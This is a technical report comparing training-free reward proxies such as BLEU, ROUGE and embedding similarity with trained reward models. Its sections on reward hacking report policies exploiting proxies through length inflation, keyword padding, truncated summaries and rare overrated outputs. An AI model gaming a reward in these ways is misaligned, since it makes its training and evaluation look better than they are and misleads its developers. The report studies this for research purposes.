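# When Cheap Training-Free Proxies Can Substitute for Trained Reward Models

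## Reward signals, trained reward models and training-free proxies

A generative model of text or images acquires most of its abilities from a very large set of examples. Developers then adjust it to make its outputs more helpful, more accurate, safer or better looking. This second stage requires a reward, a number assigned to each output that is higher for better outputs. The true objective, such as whether a physician would sign a clinical note or a reader would find an answer useful, is usually too slow and expensive to measure for every output produced in training. Developers therefore optimise a substitute, called the proxy reward, and hope that it tracks the true objective closely enough.

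The usual substitute is a trained reward model, a network fitted to human or AI preference judgments so that it scores outputs for the task at hand. It requires labels, computing time and upkeep. Scorers that need fewer resources are already available. They include a count of the words an output shares with a known good answer, a classifier built for another purpose, and a general language model instructed to grade outputs. The practical question is when such a scorer can replace a trained reward model.

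### How a reward steers a policy

The policy is the model being trained. For each prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible output y. Steering the policy means shifting probability towards outputs with high reward.

Best-of-n sampling does this without changing the model's parameters. The developer draws n outputs for a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The selected outputs follow a new distribution, and the KL divergence measures how far it is from the original. This divergence is the average, over outputs from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. Keeping the best of 16 gives a divergence of about 1.8 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and keeping the best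 of 1,000 gives about 5.9. The divergence grows slowly because the method only picks among outputs sampled from the original model.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One update has three steps:

1. The developer samples a group of G outputs from the current policy for the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64.
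2. The reward function scores each output, and the algorithm turns the scores into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std.
3. The algorithm raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers that of outputs with a negative one. It limits the size of each change, and it subtracts a penalty for KL divergence from a reference policy, which is usually the starting point.

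PPO, an older algorithm, gets its baseline from a second network that predicts the expected reward and is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is why GRPO runs tend to draw many more samples per prompt.

Step 2 matters when choosing a training-free proxy. If four outputs score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 0.498, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.502 give the same advantages. Only the ordering and relative spacing of a proxy's scores within a group affect GRPO, not their absolute level. Even a proxy that barely distinguishes the outputs in a group therefore produces a full-strength training signal, and much of that signal may be noise. If all the scores tie, there is no signal.

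With the KL penalty included, the developer is looking for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the original policy and β is the optimisation pressure. A large β means a weak penalty. (Papers on GRPO usually give the letter β to the penalty's coefficient, which is the inverse of β here.) Not everyone keeps the penalty: *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026), which presents GRPO with it, notes that recent work advocates dropping it.

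### Fitting a reward model, and what it costs

A trained reward model turns comparisons into a scale. Annotators look at two outputs for one prompt and mark the better. The developer takes a pretrained language model, swaps the layer that predicts the next word for one that returns a single number r(x, y), and assumes that the chance of annotators picking output y₁ over y₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

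P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The method is old but still competitive. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) used only this method to train eight reward models on 26 million curated pairs. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, beat every earlier open reward model on seven benchmarks.

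The first expense in training a reward model is labelled preference data. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human preference label costs about $1.30, based on what an earlier crowdsourcing project paid its workers. A synthetic example, in which one language model writes the conversation and another picks the better reply, cost them one to two cents. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model for R1 on 66,000 pairs labelled by an earlier DeepSeek model (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, that many pairs would cost about $86,000 with human labels and roughly $700 to $1,300 as synthetic examples.

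How many labels are enough is less clear. Gao and colleagues found that below about 2,000 comparisons their reward models hardly improved on chance, whatever their size. Above such a threshold, returns diminish quickly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the annotator and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best true gain that each small model could deliver grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in labels added less than the one before. For the smallest model, a plain logarithm fits almost as well (explaining 99.0% of the variance against 99.2%), so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. According to their theory, the amount of optimization a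 developer can usefully apply, measured as KL divergence, also grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) collected reported computing times for reward models, which range from a few GPU-hours to several thousand. Preparing the data can take more computing time than training the model. In one cited case, generating the training examples took about 2,457 GPU-hours and training the reward model took about 120.

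A trained reward model also needs updating as the policy changes, because the policy's outputs drift away from those the annotators compared. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version of GRPO that keeps retraining the reward model on fresh samples from the policy, mixed with 10% of older data. *DeepSeek-R1* avoids neural reward models for its reasoning tasks, partly because retraining them takes additional resources and partly because the policy exploited them during long training runs.

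Training only a small scoring head on top of a frozen language model is a middle way between a training-free proxy and a full reward model. The head scores a text from its embedding, a list of numbers (2,048 in this case) that the language model computes to summarise the content. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Reusing Embeddings*. With 10,000 training samples and 4,000 for evaluation, a head made of decision trees took 8 seconds on an ordinary processor, and a three-layer network took 28 seconds there or 33 on a graphics card. Training whole language models as reward models took 879 seconds for the small GPT-2 and 4,755 for Gemma 2B, both on the graphics card. The heads beat GPT-2 throughout. On harmlessness data, they matched the full reward models. On helpfulness data, they did as well as Gemma 2B or better when labels were few or noisy, but fell further behind it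 as labels became cleaner and more plentiful. The labels in these tests again came from a large reward model, not a person.

Training only a small head removes most of the computation but none of the preference labelling. If fitting can take eight seconds, saving GPU-hours is a weak reason to avoid a trained reward model. The case for a training-free proxy has to rest on the labels it saves, its upkeep, or its behaviour under optimisation pressure.

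### What counts as training-free

In this report, a proxy is training-free if developers use it off the shelf, without fitting it to preferences or labels for the task at hand. It may contain a trained network, as long as that network was trained for a different task. CLIP learned to match photographs with their captions, and a toxicity classifier learned to flag abusive comments. Neither learned which of two generated images or answers people prefer, so both are training-free when a developer uses them as rewards. Anyone can also download HPS and ImageReward and score images quickly, but these count as trained reward models because their makers fitted them to human choices between generated images.

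A downloaded copy of Skywork-Reward-V2 also counts as a trained reward model when a developer uses it on chat answers, even though someone else trained it. Fitting even a few weights to preference labels counts as training, but writing a prompt for a judge or setting a threshold by hand does not.

Exact checkers also need no training. For mathematics and programming, *DeepSeek-R1* took its reward from rules that compare a final answer with the known result or run code against test cases. Where such checkers exist, the choice between proxies is much less pressing. They are still proxies, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, because a checker of final answers gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

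| Family of proxy | What it reads | Needs a reference answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, such as BLEU | The words of the output and of a known good answer | Yes |
| Embedding similarity | Embeddings of the output and of a target | Yes, or a description of the goal |
| Ready-made classifier or detector | The output, sometimes with its prompt | No |
| Likelihood of a known answer | The probability that a model gives the known answer after the policy's reasoning | Yes |
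| A second model's likelihood | The probability that a separate, frozen model gives the output | Usually not |
| The model's own confidence | The policy's own probabilities, or the agreement among its samples | No |
| Prompted language model as judge | The prompt, the output and written instructions | Optional |

The families differ greatly in how much compute they need. BLEU needs no neural network and runs quickly on an ordinary CPU, while a prompted judge may be a larger model than the policy.

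### Reward hacking

Any of these scores can come apart from what it stands for. Reward hacking is the case in which the proxy reward rises while the true objective falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write J(π) for the average reward that a policy π collects. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

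J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then looks like progress and is a loss.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 even though it is worth 2 to the owner. The proxy reverses the owner's ranking, so the pair of proxy and true reward is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists among fixed cleaning plans, but one appears when the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic on half of all days scores 0.5 on this proxy and is worth 1.5, while one that cleans only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1.

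Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Language models choose their words at random, so in practice every proxy for them is hackable, including a trained reward model. The proof shows that some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward, but not that training will make that change. Skalse and colleagues leave open whether a hackable proxy may be safe under limited optimisation. The useful question is how far one can optimise a given proxy before the true reward starts to fall.

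Gao and colleagues measured this for trained reward models in 2022, and their experiment is still the reference point. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, played the part of the truth. They used its verdicts to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, optimised policies against these proxies, and tracked the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for fitted coefficients, the gold score followed

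- d · (a − b · d) under best-of-n, and
- d · (a − b · log d) under reinforcement learning.

Both curves rise and then fall while the proxy score keeps climbing. Under best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they tolerated more optimization, but their curves still peaked. The KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

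The curve turns down only if the proxy's errors are concentrated where its scores are highest. If a proxy instead equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, optimisation delivers half of the improvement measured by the proxy, but more optimisation never lowers the true reward. Gao and colleagues illustrate the harmful kind of error with answer length. Longer answers are better within the training data, the reward model extrapolates, and the policy ends up far outside the range in which the rule held. Their design could not capture the gap between what annotators mark as better and what people actually want, because their gold model defined the true reward.

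The last reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* ran for 1,700 steps but used preference-based rewards only in the final 400, because training on them for longer risked reward hacking.

### How a rare error takes over

The objective with the KL penalty has an exact solution, and it makes the mechanism plain. Define

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. For a given prompt, a little algebra turns the objective into (1/β) · log Z(x) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*. So the optimal policy takes each output's original probability, multiplies it by the exponential of β times its reward, and renormalises. An output that scores one point more than another gains on it by a factor of exp(β).

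Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study a simple case that can carry numbers. Let 99% of the original policy's outputs be good, with a true value of 0, which the proxy scores correctly. The other 1% are bad, with a true value of −1, but the proxy overrates them and places them 1 point above the good ones. After optimisation the share of bad outputs is

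0.01 · exp(β) / (0.01 · exp(β) + 0.99).

This is 1% at β = 0, about 7% at β = 2, 60% at β = 5 and 99.6% at β = 10. Over the same range, the average proxy score rises from 0.01 to almost 1, and the average true value falls from −0.01 to almost −1. Best-of-n does no better, because it keeps a bad output whenever the n outputs include one. That happens 15% of the time at n = 16 and 63% at n = 100.

*DeepSeekMath* uses a KL coefficient of 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* uses 0.001, which would correspond to β = 25 and β = 1,000. The conversion is approximate because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group and training normally stops well short of the optimum. Even so, it suggests that penalties of this size offer little protection against an overrated output by themselves, and that much of the protection comes from stopping early.

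The proxy in this example scores 99% of outputs correctly, so it would look excellent in a check on ordinary samples. Someone who reads 50 outputs from the original policy has a 60% chance of seeing no bad ones, unless they sample specifically for outputs the proxy overrates. Average accuracy on typical outputs is the easiest thing to measure about a proxy, but it doesn't show how the proxy scores the rare outputs that optimisation will make common.

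## Word overlap with a reference answer: BLEU as a reward

The simplest training-free proxies count the words that an output shares with a reference answer, a known good answer to the same prompt. The best known is BLEU, introduced in 2002, which became a standard way to grade machine translations. ROUGE, introduced in 2004, is used similarly for summaries. Researchers tried both as rewards in the 2010s and mostly gave up on them. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) returned to BLEU, training chat models with it as the reward, and came close to the results of a trained reward model.

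### How BLEU scores an answer

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU computes a precision pₙ, the share of the output's n-grams that also appear in the reference. The score is

BLEU = BP · exp(¼ · (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄)),

which is the geometric mean of the four precisions multiplied by a brevity penalty, BP. If the output has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is larger than r and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise. Without it, a two-word fragment of the reference could score very well. Repetition doesn't pay either. In the standard formula, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, an n-gram earns credit at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so writing "the" ten times earns no more than writing it once if the reference has only one.

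Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the reference is "the capital of Australia is Canberra not Sydney", which has eight words. Here are the scores of two six-word outputs:

| | "the capital of Australia is Sydney" | "Canberra is the capital of Australia" |
|---|---|---|
| Matching single words | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Matching pairs | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Matching runs of three | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
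| Matching runs of four | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Geometric mean | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Brevity penalty, exp(1 − 8/6) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| BLEU | 0.57 | 0.40 |

The false answer scores higher because it matches the reference for five words in a row and the formula gives no extra weight to the sixth word. Adding a second reference corrects the ranking, because BLEU then accepts n-grams from either reference and takes r from the one closest in length. If the second reference is "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the true answer scores 1 and the false one scores 0.80.

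*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that with a single reference, good answers to open-ended prompts often score close to zero. Low scores do no harm in GRPO, which rescales them within each group, but a group in which every output scores exactly zero gives no signal. This can happen because an output that shares no run of four words with the reference has p₄ = 0 and therefore scores 0 overall. Chang and colleagues smoothed the counts to avoid this.

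### Why earlier work gave up on overlap rewards

The early evidence against these rewards came mainly from summarisation. ROUGE measures how much of the reference the output covers, and its variant ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a news summariser on ROUGE and asked five people to rate each summary for 100 articles. The policy trained on ROUGE alone had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the least readable summaries, which often ended in short, truncated sentences. Mixing in the ordinary training loss, which teaches a model to predict the reference's next word, solved the problem.

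*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ROUGE with a learned reward on 20 articles. Three raters clearly preferred the summaries from the learned reward. Six summaries from ROUGE-L training had redundant sentences, compared with two from the learned reward. ROUGE scores could rise despite these problems. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) argues that ROUGE's flaws probably grow when researchers use it as both the reward and the evaluation metric.

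*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with trained reward models. On pairs of summaries from ordinary supervised models, ROUGE agreed with human preferences about 57% of the time. On summaries from a policy trained on human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, or chance, while the reward models agreed 62% of the time. In best-of-n selection, summary quality also peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. Under heavy optimisation, however, the reward models' scores eventually became negatively correlated with human preferences.

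In machine translation, researchers doubted the learning algorithm more than the metric. Reinforcement learning samples from the policy, so it seldom tries words to which the policy gives low probability. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) argues that training therefore mostly concentrates probability on words that were already likely, and that learning is very slow. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) responded by showing that this concentration did not explain the gains in BLEU, that training could move low-ranked words up, and that the choice of reward mattered.

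Chang and colleagues attribute their better results to stronger base models, better references written by large language models, and better training algorithms.

### How often BLEU agrees with people

Chang and colleagues tested BLEU as a judge before training any models. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers to their prompt and pick the better one. They removed ties and very short or long texts, which left 889 prompts, and collected reference answers to those prompts from several language models.

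With five references per prompt, BLEU gave the higher score to the answer the user had chosen 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer answer matched the user's choice 65.1% of the time. A reward model with 8 billion parameters achieved 76.7%. The paper reports two figures for a 27-billion-parameter reward model, 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in its detailed results, so BLEU trailed the reward models by 1.4 to 3.4 points. With 889 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so BLEU clearly beat the length rule, but its deficit against the reward models is hard to distinguish from noise.

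Agreement depended heavily on the references. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72% agreement. A single reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, gave 60.9%, which is worse than choosing by length. Long references also lowered agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much stronger than most of the other models, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared and gave only 69.5% agreement. Across the reference models, the correlation between length mismatch and agreement was −0.78.

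On a larger set of about 18,000 conversations, with Claude as the only source of references, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where answers such as "x = 1/2" and "0.5 is the solution" mean the same thing but share almost no text. ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which compares embeddings instead of words, matched human judgments about as often as BLEU. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score worked better than using either alone, so the two make partly different mistakes.

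These figures probably overstate how well BLEU ranks outputs during training. Arena pairs come from two different models, often of unequal quality, while the reward in GRPO has to rank several samples from one policy, which resemble each other much more. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE fell to chance level when comparing samples from a single, better policy. Chang and colleagues did not report that test for BLEU.

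### Training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues drew a pool of 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from Tulu 3, an open collection of instructions with answers. People wrote about 45% of the pool's reference answers, and language models wrote the rest. The researchers had the base model answer the prompts and kept the 5,000 on which its answers had the lowest BLEU. They then trained each policy with GRPO for one pass over these prompts, sampling eight answers per prompt. The reward was either BLEU against the one Tulu 3 reference or the score of the 8-billion-parameter reward model.

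The three base models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama model had to be fine-tuned on the whole pool before it could handle chat prompts. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged the results on four instruction-following benchmarks. The results were also compared with those of supervised fine-tuning, which trains the policy to reproduce the references word by word.

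| Average over four benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO with random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Using BLEU as the reward produced 89% of the reward model's improvement on Qwen2.5-7B and 61% on Qwen2.5-3B. On Llama, BLEU did slightly better than the reward model, but one pass of fine-tuning did better than both.

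The random reward is an important control because other researchers had found that random rewards can improve some Qwen models at mathematics. A gain from BLEU might therefore have had little to do with BLEU. Here a random reward raised the larger Qwen model's score by one point and lowered the smaller one's by four, so BLEU's ranking contributed to the gains.

The BLEU-trained policy also scored higher than the policy trained with the reward model on two of three tests of factual support. The tests used VeriScore, an automatic checker that splits an answer into factual claims, looks each one up on the web, and combines the share of supported claims with their number into a score. BLEU scored 89.0 against 87.0 for the reward model on the LongFact questions, and 54.2 against 50.5 on questions from a history forum. On FreshQA, which tests current knowledge, the two were nearly equal at 60.5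 and 60.7. The first two comparisons used only 100 questions each, and VeriScore does not check whether a response answers the question. When asked for the age of the world's oldest living person, the policies trained by fine-tuning, the reward model and BLEU all named Kane Tanaka, but each gave a different birth date, and VeriScore rejected all three dates.

Two of the paper's co-authors, who had not set up the task or seen any outputs before, compared outputs from the BLEU and reward-model policies on 120 prompts without knowing which was which. One rated the BLEU output better or tied in 67.5% of cases. The other did so in 52.5% and preferred the reward model's output in the other 47.5%. When both had a clear preference, they agreed only moderately more than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.34). The study rules out a gross failure, such as the broken sentences of 2017, but it is too small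 and noisy to establish that the two policies are equally good.

BLEU scores outputs much faster than a reward model, but this saves little training time. Chang and colleagues report that BLEU can be up to 48 times faster than the 8-billion-parameter reward model, using a fast implementation that takes 0.8 milliseconds per output against 39. The slower implementation they used for training takes 4.8 milliseconds, about eight times as fast as the reward model. Generating the samples and updating the policy take far longer than scoring them with either method. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, timed whole training steps on a 3-billion-parameter policy and measured 122.4 seconds with BLEU and 131.6 with a reward model, a saving of 7%.

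### How much of the result comes from the references

Anyone who can compute BLEU already has a reference answer for every prompt, and can train the policy to imitate it. Imitation looks weak in the table's first row for fine-tuning, but one pass of fine-tuning involves far fewer updates than one pass of GRPO. With equal numbers of updates, fine-tuning beat BLEU by 1.2 points on Qwen2.5-7B and by 3.9 on Qwen2.5-3B, and tied with it on Llama. Chang and colleagues note that no comparison between two such different methods is strictly fair. Still, a developer with good references and no reward model should try fine-tuning first, since it needs no sampling and did at least as well here. The case for BLEU over fine-tuning is stronger on text quality. On Qwen2.5-7B, the one-pass fine-tuned policy was wordier, more repetitive and less factual than the BLEU policy.

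The source of the references also affected the results of training. In a smaller experiment, Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,000 hardest prompts with references from different sources. The average score was 45.3 with the Tulu 3 references, 42.9 with those from OpenAI's o4-mini, 42.4 with Claude's, 41.9 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's and 41.2 with DeepSeek-V3's. With Gemini's references it was 34.6, about the same as with no training. Length is a likely cause, because Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens and the policy could write at most 512 during training. The strength of the model that wrote the references was evidently a poor guide to how well they would work, since those from the 8-billion-parameter Llama did almost as well as Claude's.

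A developer would like to choose references by checking how well BLEU agrees with people when it uses them. Across the five models that wrote references, this agreement correlated with the trained policy's score at 0.34, which Chang and colleagues call moderately strong. But with only five points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, so this one is compatible with no relationship.

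Most of these references come from chat models that other companies had already trained on human preferences. BLEU lets a developer skip the preference labels partly because someone else has paid for them. References from Claude for all 50,000 prompts cost $237, or about half a cent each, compared with the one to two cents that Banerjee and colleagues paid for a synthetic preference example. But the reward model in these experiments was free to download, so BLEU saves little money for general chat. It could save much more in a specialised field where good answers are already recorded and nobody has trained a reward model.

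How well BLEU works as a reward depends on the choice of prompts. Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.3 after training on the 1,000 hardest prompts in the pool, 40.7 with 1,000 random prompts, and 33.4 with the 1,000 easiest, which is below its score before training. One explanation is that when answers already resemble the reference, the remaining differences in BLEU mostly reflect wording.

It is also unclear how far a policy can be optimised against BLEU before quality falls. The main runs stopped after a single pass through 5,000 prompts, and Chang and colleagues report no curve of quality against KL divergence like the one Gao and colleagues measured for reward models. When the training set grew from the 1,000 hardest prompts to 5,000, the reward-model policy's score rose from 44.1 to 45.9, while the BLEU policy's fell from 45.3 to 44.6. These are single runs with small differences, and the added prompts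 were easier, so this could be noise, but it is also consistent with an early peak for BLEU.

### Results from other groups

Jiang and colleagues, at Huawei, used BLEU as a baseline for their own method. They randomly chose 10,000 prompts, with references from GPT-4o-mini, and used a newer reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2. They tested on five benchmarks and averaged three runs. Their benchmark scores can't be compared with those above, but the methods' rankings can be.

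| Average over five benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.6 | 9.6 | 40.9 |
| GRPO with random reward | 12.6 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 31.6 | 23.8 | 39.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the same prompts | 36.3 | 26.7 | 43.1 |
| GRPO with reward model | 37.3 | 28.8 | 44.3 |
| GRPO with their own reward | 39.8 | 31.1 | 46.3 |

The central finding still holds, since BLEU is far better than a random reward and achieves about three quarters of the reward model's gain on the two Qwen models. But the gap of five to six points is too large to support the claim of near parity. Part of the difference may come from choosing prompts at random, which put BLEU at a disadvantage in Chang and colleagues' own tests. Jiang and colleagues also had a reason to want BLEU to lose.

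The Llama column adds new information because training started from a finished chat model. Using BLEU as the reward made the model slightly worse, while using the reward model improved it by 3.4 points. This fits what Stiennon and colleagues found with ROUGE. Word overlap distinguishes a rambling base model's good answers from its bad ones, but it is much less useful once nearly all the answers are decent.

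*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) tests the BLEU-trained models that Chang and colleagues released. A Llama-3.1-8B trained with a reward model beat the BLEU-trained Llama by roughly 13 points on chat and creative writing. The two models had different training recipes, so it is unknown how much of the gap came from the reward.

ROUGE did worse still as a reward in a 2025 paper by Li, Chang and colleagues. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* used ROUGE-L to train small chat models that were already tuned to follow instructions. Many of its references, such as Reddit answers and text from an early OpenAI model, were weaker than those in BLEUBERI. GPT-4's average rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.59 to 3.37 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 3.21 to 2.62 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The larger model's rate of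 repeated word pairs almost doubled, from 4.7% to 8.6%.

Four of the paper's authors rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and their ratings differed from GPT-4's. They gave the larger ROUGE policy 3.31, slightly above the untrained model's 3.21. They gave the policy trained on a reward model 2.55, while GPT-4 had given it 3.99. That policy's answers averaged 710 words, up from 194 before training. The reward model and GPT-4 both scored longer answers higher, but the human raters disliked the length.

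This weakens any comparison in which a language model judges BLEU against a reward model, including the two tables above, but the direction of the error varies. In the BLEUBERI experiments, the BLEU policies wrote longer answers than the reward-model policies on both Qwen models (686 tokens against 554 for the larger one), so a judge biased toward longer answers would have favoured BLEU there.

### Tasks where good answers look alike

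*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends BLEU only when several diverse references exist and good outputs vary little. Developers still use BLEU as a reward in areas such as translation and routine medical reports, where good outputs vary less than they do in chat.

*Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) uses BLEU as a reward for a model that answers spoken questions and translates speech. It compares BLEU with other overlap metrics, namely METEOR and three versions of ROUGE. Training on each metric gave the best score on that metric, usually at the expense of the others. Training on BLEU gave the best average score. Since the evaluation used the same family of metrics, these results are weak evidence of what listeners would prefer.

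*REVA-PO* (2026) trains a model to write chest X-ray reports, using BLEU as the reward. The more obvious reward was CheXpert F1, which checks whether the report contains the same diagnoses as the radiologist's, but it varied widely among four samples for the same image, and training on it consistently collapsed early. Training with BLEU was more stable, but BLEU is further from what a physician cares about, since a report that omits the word "no" before "pneumothorax" loses very little of its score.

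### Matching key terms instead of every word

The top-ranked reward in Jiang and colleagues' table is also training-free and compares the output with a reference, but it ignores most of the reference's words. Before training, a language model lists the key points that an answer must cover and picks out keywords for each. These keywords make up about 15% of the reference. The model also writes a few short programs that check length, headings and other features of style. Scoring during training uses no neural network. Preparing the data for 10,000 prompts, with three references each, cost about $21.

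For each key point, Jiang and colleagues list the keywords in the order they occur in the reference, then do the same for the output. The score is the length of the longest common subsequence of the two lists, divided by the length of the longer list. If the reference has three keywords and the output mentions them in the same order, the score is 1. If the output then repeats all three, its list grows to six and the score falls to 0.5.

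That denominator was essential. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the formula with the plain share of keywords that appear anywhere in the output, the average score of Qwen2.5-3B fell from 31.1 to 17.8, well below its score with BLEU as the reward. The policy had learned to write extremely long answers, which eventually mention every keyword. BLEU prevents this more crudely, because every unmatched word lowers its precision.

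## Embedding similarity as a reward, in text and in simulated control

BLEU gives almost no credit for expressing the reference's meaning in different words. A natural remedy is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes to summarise its inputs. Texts or images with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together, so a developer can use an existing network and reward outputs whose embeddings are close to a target's. For a language model, the target is usually a reference answer. For a simulated robot, it can be a single sentence describing the goal, and the reward depends on how close its embedding is to that of an image of the scene.

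### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖).

The dot product u · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The length ‖u‖ is the square root of u · u. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

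Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but an invented one with three is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the reference is "The drug is safe" and its embedding is (4, 3, 0), which has Euclidean length 5.

| Output | Embedding | Cosine with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| "The medicine does no harm" | (3, 4, 0) | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| "The drug is not safe" | (4, 3, 1) | 25 / (5 × 5.10) = 0.98 |
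| "The train is late" | (0, 3, 4) | 9 / (5 × 5) = 0.36 |

The paraphrase shares only the word "the" with the reference, so BLEU would score it near zero, while cosine similarity scores it far above the unrelated sentence. But the false statement scores even higher, because it differs from the reference in only one respect. These embeddings are made up, but experiments with real ones have found the same kind of error.

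### BERTScore and sentence embeddings

BERTScore, introduced in 2019, applies cosine similarity token by token, where a token is a word or piece of a word. A language model gives each token an embedding that depends on the surrounding text. BERTScore matches each output token to the most similar reference token and averages the similarities to get the precision, P. It then matches each reference token to the most similar output token and averages those similarities to get the recall, R. The final score, F1, is 2PR / (P + R).

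Suppose the reference is "feline slept", the output is "cat dozed soundly", and the cosines are:

| | feline | slept |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| dozed | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| soundly | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Precision is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.70, recall is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, and F1 is 0.77, although the two texts have no word in common. The extra word "soundly" lowered precision but left recall unchanged. A policy that optimises recall alone can therefore add words with almost no penalty, and some of them may match words in the reference.

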